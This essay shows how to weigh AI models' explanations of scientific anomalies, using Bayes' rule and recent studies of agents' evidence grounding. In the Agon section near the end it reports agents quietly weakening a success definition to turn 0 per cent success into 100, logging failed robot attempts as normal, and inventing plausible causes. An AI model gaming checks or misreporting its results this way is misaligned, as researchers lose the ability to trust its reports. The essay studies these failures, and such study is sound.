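If the model writes just as fluently when the mechanism is wrong, its fluency has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the chemist's mind. The model's choice of mechanism is evidence only to the extent that it depends on the cause of the peak. Researchers can measure in controlled tests whether the model would have named the solvent reaction whatever the data looked like. If it would have, its choice should not change the chemist's mind either.

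People tend to give explanations more weight than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event overestimated the chance that it would happen. Tania Lombrozo found in 2007 that people sometimes grossly overrate simple explanations compared with complicated ones. Extra detail can also mislead. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen points out that a theory that extends another has more ways of being false. "The peak comes from the solvent" is at least as probable as "the peak comes from the solvent, which reacted because the inlet was too hot", even though the second sounds better informed. This holds only when one claim adds to another; the more detailed of two rival explanations may well be more probable.

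An explanation can also contain reasons that the chemist can check. For example, it might include the claim that the unexpected peak is heavier than her product by exactly the mass of one solvent molecule. If she had missed this and confirms it, the mass difference should make her much more confident in the explanation. She should count it only once, as a fact about the spectrum, and not again as part of the model's endorsement.

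### What a discriminating test adds

The chemist now repeats the measurement with a solvent in which deuterium, a heavier isotope, replaces the ordinary hydrogen. If solvent molecules are part of the unknown substance, the peak should move to a higher mass. She puts the probability of this at 0.9 if the model's explanation is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, since some contaminants also pick up deuterium. The peak moves, so the likelihood ratio is 9, the odds go from 1/2 to 4.5, and her belief in the explanation rises from 0.33 to 0.82. If the peak had not moved, her belief would have fallen to 0.05.

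Without the model's endorsement, the same test would have raised her probability from 0.25 to 0.75, so the endorsement added only about 0.07 to the final 0.82. The model may have helped much more by prompting her to run the test.

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that scientists should demand tests like this of any explanation they build with the help of AI. They write mainly about attribution methods and related tools, but the argument applies equally to language models. Without testable predictions, they say, such explanations risk becoming "just so stories", a label critics gave to evolutionary accounts that a biologist could invent for any trait. A testable explanation must be precise enough that researchers can state what would make them reject it.

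Boge and Mosig spell this out with a measure that they take from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not-E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not-E)]

The measure runs from −1 to 1 and is about 0.9 for the chemist's deuterium test. When two incompatible hypotheses both explain the earlier data, a new result can rule one out if one hypothesis explains the result almost perfectly and the other explains its absence almost perfectly. For example, the British navy gave its sailors lemons for scurvy from 1797, but the remedy kept failing for more than a century. One hypothesis was that any citrus juice cured scurvy, and another was that the cure was a particular substance plentiful only in fresh lemons. Both explained the early successes, but only the second explained why boiled juice and West Indian limes failed.

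### When a second model agrees

Asking a second model is quicker than running another experiment. If the second model is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the chemist's belief from 0.33 to 0.43. If it always agrees with the first, its agreement was certain whatever the cause of the peak, so the ratio is 1 and her belief stays at 0.33. If it repeats the first model's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently, the ratio is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 1.19, and her belief rises to 0.37. Even with full independence, she would need six more models to agree to outweigh the deuterium test.

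Scientists have misjudged agreement of this kind before. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) describes the Piltdown skull, which was found in an English gravel pit in 1912 and seemed to belong to an early human ancestor. Several scientists argued that a human skull and an ape's jaw had ended up together by chance. They gave up this view when the same combination appeared at a second site, because such a coincidence was unlikely to happen twice. In fact, a hoaxer had planted the bones at both sites. The second find ruled out chance but not fraud, because one forger could easily produce both finds.

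Boge and Mosig argue that agreement supports a hypothesis when it rules out a rival explanation of the first result. When Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water, a vital force in the pollen could have explained the motion. He ruled that out by observing the same motion in lifeless materials. A second model's agreement makes it less likely that the first model's answer was a random error, but it doesn't rule out that both models learned to favour the same explanation from the same literature. Seeing the first model's reasoning may also influence the second. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports this problem in models that judge answers about images.

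### The best of a bad lot

The chemist's three probabilities added up to one, which would be right only if her list covered every possible cause. Scientists often choose the candidate on such a list that best explains the evidence, taking into account simplicity, generality and fit with established theories. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently concluded that the best explanation was an undiscovered planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune.

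Van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the best available explanation may be only the best of a bad lot. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, restates the objection. Even if the best explanation of the evidence were generally true, scientists can choose only among the explanations they have come up with. To conclude that the best of these is true, they need a reason to think that the true one is among them. At OPERA, the explanations the physicists had come up with did not include the loose cable.

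One reply is to add a catch-all to the list, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. The list must then contain the truth, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a catch-all usually makes no definite predictions, so nobody can say how well it explains anything. The chemist's "something new" has this weakness. She assumed a 0.1 probability that the peak would move if something new were the cause, but she had almost no basis for that figure.

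Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton proposed accepting the best explanation only if it is also good enough. Nobody has a precise standard for this, and a language model that writes well will often meet an informal one. Theo Kuipers proposed a weaker conclusion, that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the other candidates. That is enough to decide what to test next, but not to announce a cause. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, argues that van Fraassen's objection defeats only badly formulated versions of inference to the best explanation, and offers a version meant to survive it. Whichever formulation is right, researchers still have to worry about causes that nobody has thought of.

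Philosophers also disagree about whether a good explanation deserves extra credit beyond what Bayes' rule gives it. Van Fraassen argued that a rule awarding such credit could lead someone to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Defenders reply that the loss may be worth it if the rule leads people to the truth faster, as some of Igor Douven's work suggests. Douven also found in experiments that people who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to be more accurate. But extra credit makes sense only where better explanations are more often true, and that connection is weaker when a model can explain false hypotheses as attractively as true ones.

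### Whether models lengthen the list

A model could ease the bad-lot problem by suggesting causes that nobody in the laboratory had considered. Bayes' rule does not give a new hypothesis a prior probability, so the researcher has to take some probability from the existing hypotheses, most naturally from the catch-all. Even so, a new hypothesis that she can test may be far more useful than the model's opinion of the old ones.

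Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, doubt that models add much variety. Developers train models towards answers that human raters prefer, which tends to favour familiar ideas. The scientific literature also leaves out most failed experiments and much practical knowledge, including which measurements show signs of known artefacts. If so, models may be weakest on artefacts, which are often the most probable explanation of an anomaly. Data from failed experiments can be valuable. In a 2016 study, a machine-learning model trained on previously unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new vanadium selenites than experienced chemists.

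Bisht and colleagues tested twelve models from four companies on 50 materials-science papers and 52 biology papers. In one task, the models read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to recover the hypothesis behind them, so similar answers were desirable. In the other, they read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend it. The team collected ten answers per model for each paper and task, and used numerical representations of their meaning to measure how similar they were. In materials science, the new hypotheses had an average similarity of 0.64 when they came from different companies' models and 0.72 when they came from the same model. In biology, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76.

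The team also estimated how many distinct ideas a batch of ten hypotheses contained. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model contained 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models contained only 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

For a researcher with only one idea, even 2.9 could be an improvement. The gain is smaller for a field in which every laboratory consults similar models, because the laboratories will tend to get the same list. The experiment is limited as evidence about anomalies because the models were extending published work, not diagnosing odd results, and because two hypotheses with similar wording may differ in the one detail that matters. It also did not compare the models with a group of human scientists, who might have repeated one another too. Still, it suggests that a model from another company is a poor substitute for an independent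 check.

### Blaming something else

A failed test doesn't necessarily refute an explanation. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that scientists can never test a hypothesis in isolation. To predict anything from it, they also need assumptions about the instruments, the samples and the surroundings, and if the prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be at fault. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge, and it is now called the Duhem–Quine thesis.

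The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the difficulty with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, inside it. Both proposals were reasonable at the time, but Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

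Larry Laudan replied that being able to rescue any hypothesis does not make every rescue reasonable. Quine's defenders can answer that the standards for a reasonable rescue are themselves open to revision. That matters for a general theory of knowledge, but researchers in a laboratory can usually take their standards for granted and ask how far a particular rescue should change their beliefs. Suppose the chemist's peak had not moved, and the model's next explanation had been that the deuterated solvent was impure. She had already allowed for such mishaps by giving the test only a 0.9 chance of success. The excuse adds nothing to her belief of 0.05 unless somebody checks the solvent and finds it impure.

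Chinn and Brewer classified how people respond to data that contradict their theory, using examples from the history of science and from experiments on children and students. Their categories depend on whether people accept the data, explain them (or explain them away), and change the theory.

| Response | Accept the data? | Give an explanation? | Change the theory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
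| Ignore | No | No | No | Reports that hot water freezes faster than cold dropped out of the literature after thermodynamics arrived |
| Reject | No | Yes | No | Astronomers blamed Galileo's telescope for what he saw |
| Exclude | Perhaps | No | No | Physicists left Brownian motion to other disciplines |
| Hold in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | Newtonians expected to explain Mercury's orbit eventually |
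| Reinterpret | Yes | Yes | No | Sceptics of the meteor theory of extinction said the iridium in a clay layer had seeped down from limestone above |
| Make a peripheral change | Yes | Yes | In part | An opponent of Galileo embedded the Moon's mountains in a clear crystal sphere |
| Change theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chemists abandoned phlogiston for oxygen |

*An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) added uncertainty about the data's validity as an eighth response. Several of these responses are often correct. Most physicists, for example, were right to reject OPERA's result.

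In *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, Chinn and Brewer (1992) gave 54 undergraduates either one piece of evidence or a five-page case for the theory that a meteor caused the extinctions at the end of the Cretaceous period, then presented contrary evidence. In each group, more than half of the responses rejected the contrary evidence. Students who had read the long case changed theory in 23 per cent of responses, compared with 39 per cent for the others. The students were reading about an unfamiliar subject, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often working scientists reject data.

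Chinn and Brewer also argue that people accept anomalous data more readily when somebody offers a plausible mechanism. Alfred Wegener had good evidence that continents move, including matching fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, but his idea became respectable only when plate tectonics explained what could move them. A language model can supply a mechanism within seconds for any response in the table. In a 1979 study that Chinn and Brewer describe, people read research that contradicted their views on capital punishment and became less sure of those views. They then read a critique of the research's methods, rejected the research, and ended up more convinced of their original views. A researcher who asks a model what is wrong with an unwelcome result is asking for such a critique, and the model can probably write one whether or not the result is sound.

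### Working with rough numbers

One objection to this arithmetic is that researchers don't know the probabilities. Nobody measured the chemist's 0.70 or the model's 0.6, and another competent chemist might choose different figures. If the first chemist's starting belief in the solvent reaction had been 0.10, the model's answer and the deuterium test together would have raised it to 0.60. A starting belief of 0.50 would have risen to 0.93. That range is too wide to settle whether she should publish. Writing the figures to two decimal places may also make guesses look like measurements.

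A researcher can still use rough values to rank the checks worth making. Bisht and colleagues recommend that AI systems choose experiments by expected information gain, the average amount by which a result would reduce uncertainty, and a human can do the same. The gain is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. After the first model's answer, the deuterium test would yield about 0.48 bits about whether the solvent reaction is the cause. A second, fully independent model would yield about 0.08, and one that always agrees with the first would yield nothing. Suppose the chemist had been too optimistic about the test, and the peak would move with probability 0.8 if the explanation were right and 0.3 if it were wrong. The test would still yield 0.17 bits, about twice as much as the independent model. She might reasonably ask the second model anyway, since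 that takes a minute and the test may take a day, but she shouldn't replace the test with its answer.

The ranking would change if the models rarely proposed the solvent reaction when it was not the cause, so the 0.6 is the figure most worth replacing with a measurement. The chemist can show the model spectra whose unexpected peaks have other, confirmed causes and count how often it still proposes the solvent reaction.

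## Controlled tests of whether models' explanations follow the data

The chemist needed to know how often a model would name the solvent reaction when something else had caused the peak. Researchers have begun to measure this kind of error by giving AI agents data that the researchers already know how to interpret. They then change the data or the conditions and check whether the agents' answers still hold.

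### Changing the data and asking again

An answer has evidence grounding if it changes when someone removes or reverses the data that support it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested for this in agents that analyse single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. They searched 193 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built from the conclusions of published studies, for those that a single statistic from the supplied files could settle. They found 22, then dropped four because the data did not support the benchmark's own answer, which left 18.

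For each question, Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the data:

- Intact: they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the labels, which left the evidence unchanged.
- Withdrawn: they deleted the gene in question, removed a group of cells or made the groups equal, so that the data no longer settled the question.
- Reversed: they swapped or moved values so that the data supported a different option.

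The researchers chose the statistic in advance and recomputed it on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. During development, one agent had detected a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file, so they rewrote every file, including the originals, with the same program.

One question was which gene marks endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon; the answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the file, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the gene was missing but still chose it, as "the only option left". They then swapped PECAM1's values with those of PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, so that PAX7 had the endothelial pattern. All 16 runs had given PECAM1 with the original data, and 11 still did after the swap.

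The table gives the results for all 18 questions, in per cent. Biomni is a biomedical agent, here running Claude Sonnet 5. Zhang and Li ran it only once per question, but ran the others three times.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
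| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni | 100 | not tested | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude models scored an average of 95 per cent with the data and 83 per cent with only the question and some background. After Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the agents' answers would still have earned 77 per cent of the benchmark's credit. The agents said the data could not settle the question in only 35 per cent of these runs, and in most of those they gave the original answer anyway. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents followed the data in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent. Harmless edits changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent, so chance does not explain the changes that followed the other edits.

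Evidence-grounded accuracy, the last column, combines these results. It is the probability that an agent does all of the following on the same question:

- gives the correct answer on the original data;
- changes its answer, or reports that the data are insufficient, when the evidence is gone;
- gives the new answer when the evidence points to it.

The Claude models averaged 41 per cent. Under a stricter version, which requires the agent to say that the evidence is missing, every agent fell between 17 and 28 per cent.

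### Why one run cannot settle the matter

Zhang and Li prove that nobody can establish evidence grounding from a single run. Two agents could run the same code on the original data, read the same output and write the same explanation, even if only one of them would change its answer given reversed data. A judge who has only the original run sees identical logs for both agents and must give them the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

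The proof rules out only certainty, so a log can still be useful evidence. If an agent's code computes a statistic and the answer matches it, the answer is more likely to depend on the data than if the agent never opened the file. But testing that dependence directly requires a second run with altered data.

Language models asked to grade the runs did not detect the problem either. Zhang and Li gave two of these judges the benchmark's answer and a condensed record of each analysis, without mentioning that the data might have been edited. The judges usually scored agents that followed reversed data below agents that ignored it. When Zhang and Li told the judges that matching the benchmark's answer was not enough, and that the agent's own analysis had to support its conclusion, the ranking mostly reversed.

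### Hiding the names of genes

An agent might ignore reversed data because it cannot analyse them or because they contradict its prior knowledge. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions and their data files with a meaningless code. The measurements stayed the same, but an agent could no longer use prior knowledge of what a gene such as PECAM1 does.

Without data, the Claude models' accuracy on these questions fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to guessing. With data, it fell only from 94 to 91 per cent, so the agents could do the analysis. The agents followed reversed data in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58 per cent, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39 to 69 per cent.

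These results provide the kind of figure that the chemist had to guess. With real gene names, the agents gave the original answer about 94 per cent of the time when the data supported it and about 36 per cent of the time when the data pointed elsewhere. The answer therefore had a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.6 as evidence that the data supported it. With the names hidden, the figures were 91 and 4 per cent, for a ratio of about 23, so the same model's answer was much stronger evidence about the same measurements when it could not recognise the genes.

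Prior knowledge is probably not the whole explanation, since coded names also remove other clues. In the main experiment, agents followed reversals about as often on questions they could answer without data as on the rest. If prior knowledge alone held them back, we would expect those rates to differ. Hiding names also helped less when the evidence was missing. The agents checked the three genes still in the file, found that none fitted, and chose the fourth by elimination.

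The answer format caused part of that problem. When Zhang and Li let the agents answer that the data were insufficient, they did so in 57 per cent of runs with withdrawn evidence and in none with the original data. Credit for the original answer on withdrawn data fell from 77 to 31 per cent. A researcher who asks "which of these caused the anomaly?" forces a similar choice.

An answer can be grounded in the data and still be wrong. On four synthetic genetics problems, where recall was of little use, Zhang and Li's agents had low accuracy, even though their answers tracked the reversed data about as consistently as repeated runs on unchanged data agreed with each other. In one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 between two groups, when the true value was 2.40. After Zhang and Li swapped the groups, it estimated −1.87, when the true value was −2.40.

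The study has only 18 questions because its authors built and checked each altered data set by hand. Its estimates are therefore imprecise. For Opus 5.5, the 95 per cent interval for the share of reversals it followed runs from 39 to 80 per cent. The answers to the questions are also in the published literature, so models could rely on recall more than they could with a new phenomenon.

### When an agent is right to overrule the data

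Keeping the textbook answer when the data contradict it is sometimes good science. RHO is the gene for rhodopsin, the light-sensitive pigment in the retina's rod cells. Zhang and Li moved its activity from rods to cones in the data, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 found it highest in cones. The agent concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods, stating that it relied on known biology and not on the RHO data. This answer counts as a failure under evidence-grounded accuracy, even though the agent had diagnosed the anomaly correctly, because Zhang and Li had altered that column.

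Researchers can use Bayes' rule to decide such cases. Suppose a biologist puts the odds at 100,000 to 1 that rods make more rhodopsin than cones, as textbooks say, and thinks that one file in 1,000 contains an error that would reverse the two. A file showing the reverse is about 1,000 times as likely if the textbooks are wrong as if they are right. That lowers the odds to 100 to 1 in the textbooks' favour, so she should still suspect the file. If a second laboratory's independent data showed the same reversal, the odds would become 10 to 1 against the textbooks, and she should then doubt their claim.

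This justifies distrusting an odd result only where prior knowledge is strong and the result is likely to be an error. Some of Zhang and Li's reversals, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types, contradicted nothing well established, yet agents followed these in 67 per cent of runs, only slightly more often than average. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. A biologist learns of the anomaly, and can investigate it, only if the agent writes something like "the data point to cones, but I think the column is wrong" rather than just "rods". A separate question about how well the data support the answer may give her some warning, since only 13 per cent of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal claimed full support.

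Siding with the literature does the most harm when the anomaly is real. Bisht and colleagues recall that in 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which no periodic crystal could produce under accepted theory. It came from quasicrystals, whose atoms are ordered but do not repeat periodically, and Shechtman later received a Nobel prize for the discovery. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. People are prone to the same mistake, as many crystallographers were hostile to the observation for years. Bisht and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Ding and Li in which language models working in simulated laboratories could extend known results, but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

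Models seem able to judge whether a result supports or contradicts a hypothesis when asked directly. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models weighed a series of results for or against a stated hypothesis, such as that a drug makes a certain gene more active. On average, every model's belief in the hypothesis rose after supporting results and fell after contrary ones, although the size of the change varied widely and one version of Qwen3 overreacted. If the same is true of Zhang and Li's agents, their weakness may be that they don't base their answers on results they understand.

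### A correct result with the wrong mechanism

An agent can analyse its data carefully and still give a false explanation of them. Mechanism fidelity means that the mechanism in a system's explanation is correct and holds in all the conditions claimed for it. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, tested mechanism fidelity with a problem from particle physics and calls the failure to achieve it "correct answer, wrong mechanism".

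The agents worked with a simulated light sensor in glacial ice. A charged particle emits a flash called Cherenkov light when it moves through ice faster than light does. The agents had to find out whether photon arrival times at one sensor could be used to tell muons from electrons. They could vary the distance between the particle's path and the sensor from 10 to 25 metres, with 50 particles per run.

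A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle. Light from the short stretch of track that points at the sensor arrives first, within a few nanoseconds, and scattered light trails in later. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light is spread over about ten nanoseconds. A good way to tell them apart is therefore the fraction of early light:

f_early(W) = (photons arriving within W of the first photon) / (all photons in the event)

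With a window W of about one nanosecond, this fraction is higher for muons.

Eulig used four prompts that gave the agents different amounts of help:

- An open-ended prompt posed the question and explained how to run the simulation.
- A scaffolded prompt added five compulsory steps, one of which was to write a section on what could be wrong.
- A control prompt supplied the formula for early light and the physics behind it.
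- A biased prompt supplied two background claims. One, that muon light has a wider spread of arrival times, was partly correct. The other, that electrons produce more early light, was false.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each prompt five times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attempted every prompt once, for a total of 28 episodes.

None of the five Opus agents with the open-ended prompt found the one-nanosecond measure. Three of them computed a variant with a relative window, counting the photons that arrived in the first 20 to 25 per cent of the time between an event's first and last photon. Eulig later computed the fixed one-nanosecond window on the same events:

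| Measure | Distance | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative window | 10 m | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Relative window | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fixed window of 1 ns | 10 m | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Fixed window of 1 ns | 17 m | 0.28 | 0.14 |

At 10 metres the relative window, which covers the first quarter of the range of arrival times, separated the particles well. The agents said this was because the electron's compact shower concentrated its light at the leading edge of the pulse, but the fixed window shows that muons have the sharper leading edge. The relative window's result depended mostly on the number of photons. An electron event typically had 114 photons and a muon event 14, so the electron event was more likely to include a few very late arrivals, which lengthen the window. If the last photon arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the window lasts 25 nanoseconds and takes in most of the flash;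 if it arrives after 20, the window lasts only five. At 25 metres both kinds of event had about four photons, and the difference disappeared.

All three agents detected that the separation faded and limited their claims to short distances. They correctly identified where the measure worked but gave the wrong explanation for it, so a well-hedged report can still contain an unsound explanation. The agents put other measures first in their reports, such as the number of photons, so Eulig's verdict applies to a supporting claim and not to their main recommendation.

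All five Opus agents with the biased prompt tested the false claim about electrons and rejected it. One of them then recommended a different measure, the spread of arrival times, without testing its own reasoning against the data. It said the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons. It also dismissed early light as unreliable, although its table had muons ahead at every distance.

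In total, Eulig found a correct result with a false mechanism in 4 of the 20 Opus episodes and 3 of the 8 Gemini episodes. In another Gemini episode the result itself did not hold up, so Eulig counted it as an ordinary failure. The abstract of *Position* on the conference website gives 4 of 8, so the count evidently depends on how Eulig classified a borderline case. With the control prompt, every agent computed the measure correctly, and the five Opus agents also flagged that it became unreliable at 25 metres. With the scaffolded prompt, Opus gave no false mechanisms, but both Gemini models did. Even for Opus, the prompt's benefit was limited, because most of the agents stopped using arrival times and counted photons instead.

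All the episodes came from a single simulation with a handful of runs per prompt, and one person classified them afterward. This is enough to show that the failure occurs, but it gives little indication of how common it is.

### Testing a mechanism under new conditions

Eulig proposes a cheap way to catch such errors, the regime-shift check. It has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that the agent gives for its result.
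2. Derive a prediction from it about which quantity should be larger under neighbouring conditions that the agent did not use to support the claim.
3. Find data for those conditions, or run the simulation once more.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim before anyone accepts it.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that electron showers spread arrival times more widely than muon tracks at any distance. A researcher using the regime-shift check would test this claim at 20 metres. The model's own data contradicted it there and at 25 metres. The check is a discriminating test that needs only the agent's explanation and a trustworthy source of data.

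The check caught four of the seven false mechanisms. Eulig caught the other three, the relative-window cases, by recomputing the fixed-window measure on the agents' own data. That recomputation works only when someone already knows the right measure, so it is suitable for repeating known physics but of little use for a new anomaly. Eulig also designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so the perfect score shows only that they fit these cases. A fair test would use new explanations, some known to be right and others wrong.

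Passing the check does not prove a mechanism is true, because a false one may predict correctly at every distance tested. Failing it can also be misleading when the data are noisy. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that muons always have the wider spread, but its run at 25 metres showed the opposite. It attributed the reversal to extra scattering and still called the measure robust. When Eulig combined many runs, muons did have the wider spread at 25 metres, so the reversal was a chance fluctuation and the agent had made up a physical cause for it. With 50 particles per run, a researcher should repeat a failed check before rejecting the mechanism.

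In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) found a similar gap between prediction and explanation in simulated worlds with slightly altered laws. In one world, drag increased with speed to the power 1.6, rather than the power 1 of the familiar linear law. An agent running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code predicted new data successfully in all five trials of this world but identified the altered law in only one. In one of the other four trials, its own analysis favoured a power of about 1.54, but it reported the linear law because that was simpler. In a world with an altered law of gravity, the agent identified the law in four of five trials but predicted well in only one, perhaps because small errors build up over many orbits.

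Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials. Only two of those used unaltered laws, so the results cannot show that familiarity with the standard law caused the errors. Even so, they show that accurate predictions of unseen data are weak support for a mechanism if a rival mechanism would have predicted those data almost as well.

### What agents do with the evidence they collect

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined the steps agents took to reach an answer. They ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Some domains, such as molecular simulation, mainly required carrying out a known procedure. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, for example to identify unknown ions in a solution, work out a molecule's structure from its spectra,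 or infer the layout of a hidden electrical circuit.

Agents did well on guided procedures, but in the hardest versions of the ion and molecule tasks, even the best combination of model and software scored below 60 per cent. A model's measured reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, and the software that connected it to its tools accounted for 1.5 per cent.

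The team then analysed a sample of the agents' written records, or traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each message as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement or a commitment to an answer, and linked them with relations such as "this evidence contradicts that hypothesis". A program searched the resulting diagrams for patterns and counted a piece of evidence as ignored if it had no link to anything later.

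In one trace, an agent asked a tool for molecules matching a chemical formula and received a list of 20 that included the right one. It then guessed structures one at a time without using the list.

Ríos-García and colleagues report that agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of traces, made untested claims in 53 per cent, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26 per cent. Only 7 per cent of traces contained several tests of the same hypothesis.

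The 68 per cent is the share of traces in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, so an agent that used 19 results and neglected the twentieth could count. Longer investigations give more opportunities for this. The 26 per cent is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent had nothing to revise because no evidence contradicted its hypothesis, so it does not mean that agents disregarded three refutations out of four. The paper's table of results by model measures how often agents disregarded contradictions more directly, with 8 to 24 per cent of traces containing an unresolved one. The table calls for caution, however, because it conflicts with the accompanying text. For evidence ignored by Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the table gives 81 per cent and the text gives 88.

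The coding method may also have inflated the count of ignored evidence. The team told the coding model to leave out any link it was unsure of, and the program counted a missing link as neglect. The model also read the traces in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could have missed evidence that an agent used much later. Three experts checked 25 of the 626 traces and agreed with the model's coding 95.7 per cent of the time. Their agreement supports the labels and links the model produced, but it is weaker evidence that the model left none out. The traces also contain only what the agents wrote, which may not be what determined their answers.

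Ríos-García and colleagues also ran experiments that do not depend on this coding, in which they started some agents partway through an earlier run. In the ion and molecule tasks, the opening steps of a successful run helped little, and success improved only when the agent received almost the whole solution. Agents that started from the late steps of a failed run succeeded 12 per cent of the time or less. If a model has already produced a long argument for a wrong explanation, a researcher may do better to start a new conversation than to ask it to reconsider.

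The team concludes that better software around the model will not repair these habits, and that developers must train models to reason differently. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the claim about software. In that study, an ordinary planning agent moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence and back but never stated how a result had changed its belief. When the researchers imposed a protocol that required a recorded belief for each hypothesis and tied every change to a piece of evidence, the agent completed the full cycle, including stated changes in belief. Such a record makes an investigation easier to audit, but it does not prove that the evidence changed the answer.

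Kevin Jablonka, who co-wrote the study of traces, argues in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that scientists can't usually trust a result without trusting the process behind it. He is right about results that nobody can check separately, but trust in the process matters much less when somebody can test a suggestion.

### Explaining away bad results

The controlled tests mostly use ordinary data with a known answer. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) developed Agon, a system that runs research projects with teams of AI agents, and used it in more than ten fields over three months. Their report, *AGON*, describes what happened when the agents met unexpected failures in their own experiments.

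In one project, a bug inverted the reward in a search program, so the program explored the worst available option at every step. When the developers asked the AI system why performance was poor, it replied that the search method's preference for exploration was occasionally finding good moves in failed branches. The explanation sounded reasonable and used the right technical vocabulary, but the system had not checked the reward values, which would have exposed the bug. Sun and colleagues call this "plausible false attribution".

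They also describe agents "moving the goalposts". In one case, an agent came to accept a tracking error of five metres. In another, the success rate jumped from zero to 100 per cent because an agent had quietly weakened the definition of success. Sometimes agents missed an anomaly. A robot's control program never touched its target in 1,280 attempts, but the system reported every attempt as normal. Agents also announced that a program was learning because its training error had fallen, although its success rate at the task remained zero.

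Sun and colleagues classify false attribution as invisible to the system, meaning none of its agents could detect it, not even those assigned to audit the work. They conclude that a human scientist has to keep watching for it.

This testimony comes from people who used the system heavily, and it has weaknesses. They do not report how often each failure occurred, which models were responsible, or how often the agents explained a bad result correctly. Failures that only humans can catch also suit their slogan, "machines scale, humans steer". However, developers have little reason to invent embarrassing faults in their own product. In the inverted reward case, checking the agent's own data would have refuted its explanation, and Eulig documented the same kind of error under controlled conditions.

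### Stronger models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since these experiments. Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and Eulig's models were also older than those in Zhang and Li's study. Nobody appears to have repeated any of the three studies on the newest models, so the percentages describe only the models tested and may be out of date.

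The closest work to a replication addresses similar questions. *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (July 2026), from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a game called CausalGame. A model sends simulated drones into battle and has a budget for experiments to discover the hidden rules that determine which drones survive. Leading models ran experiments and refined their designs, but they rarely worked out why the surviving drones survived, and they usually lost.

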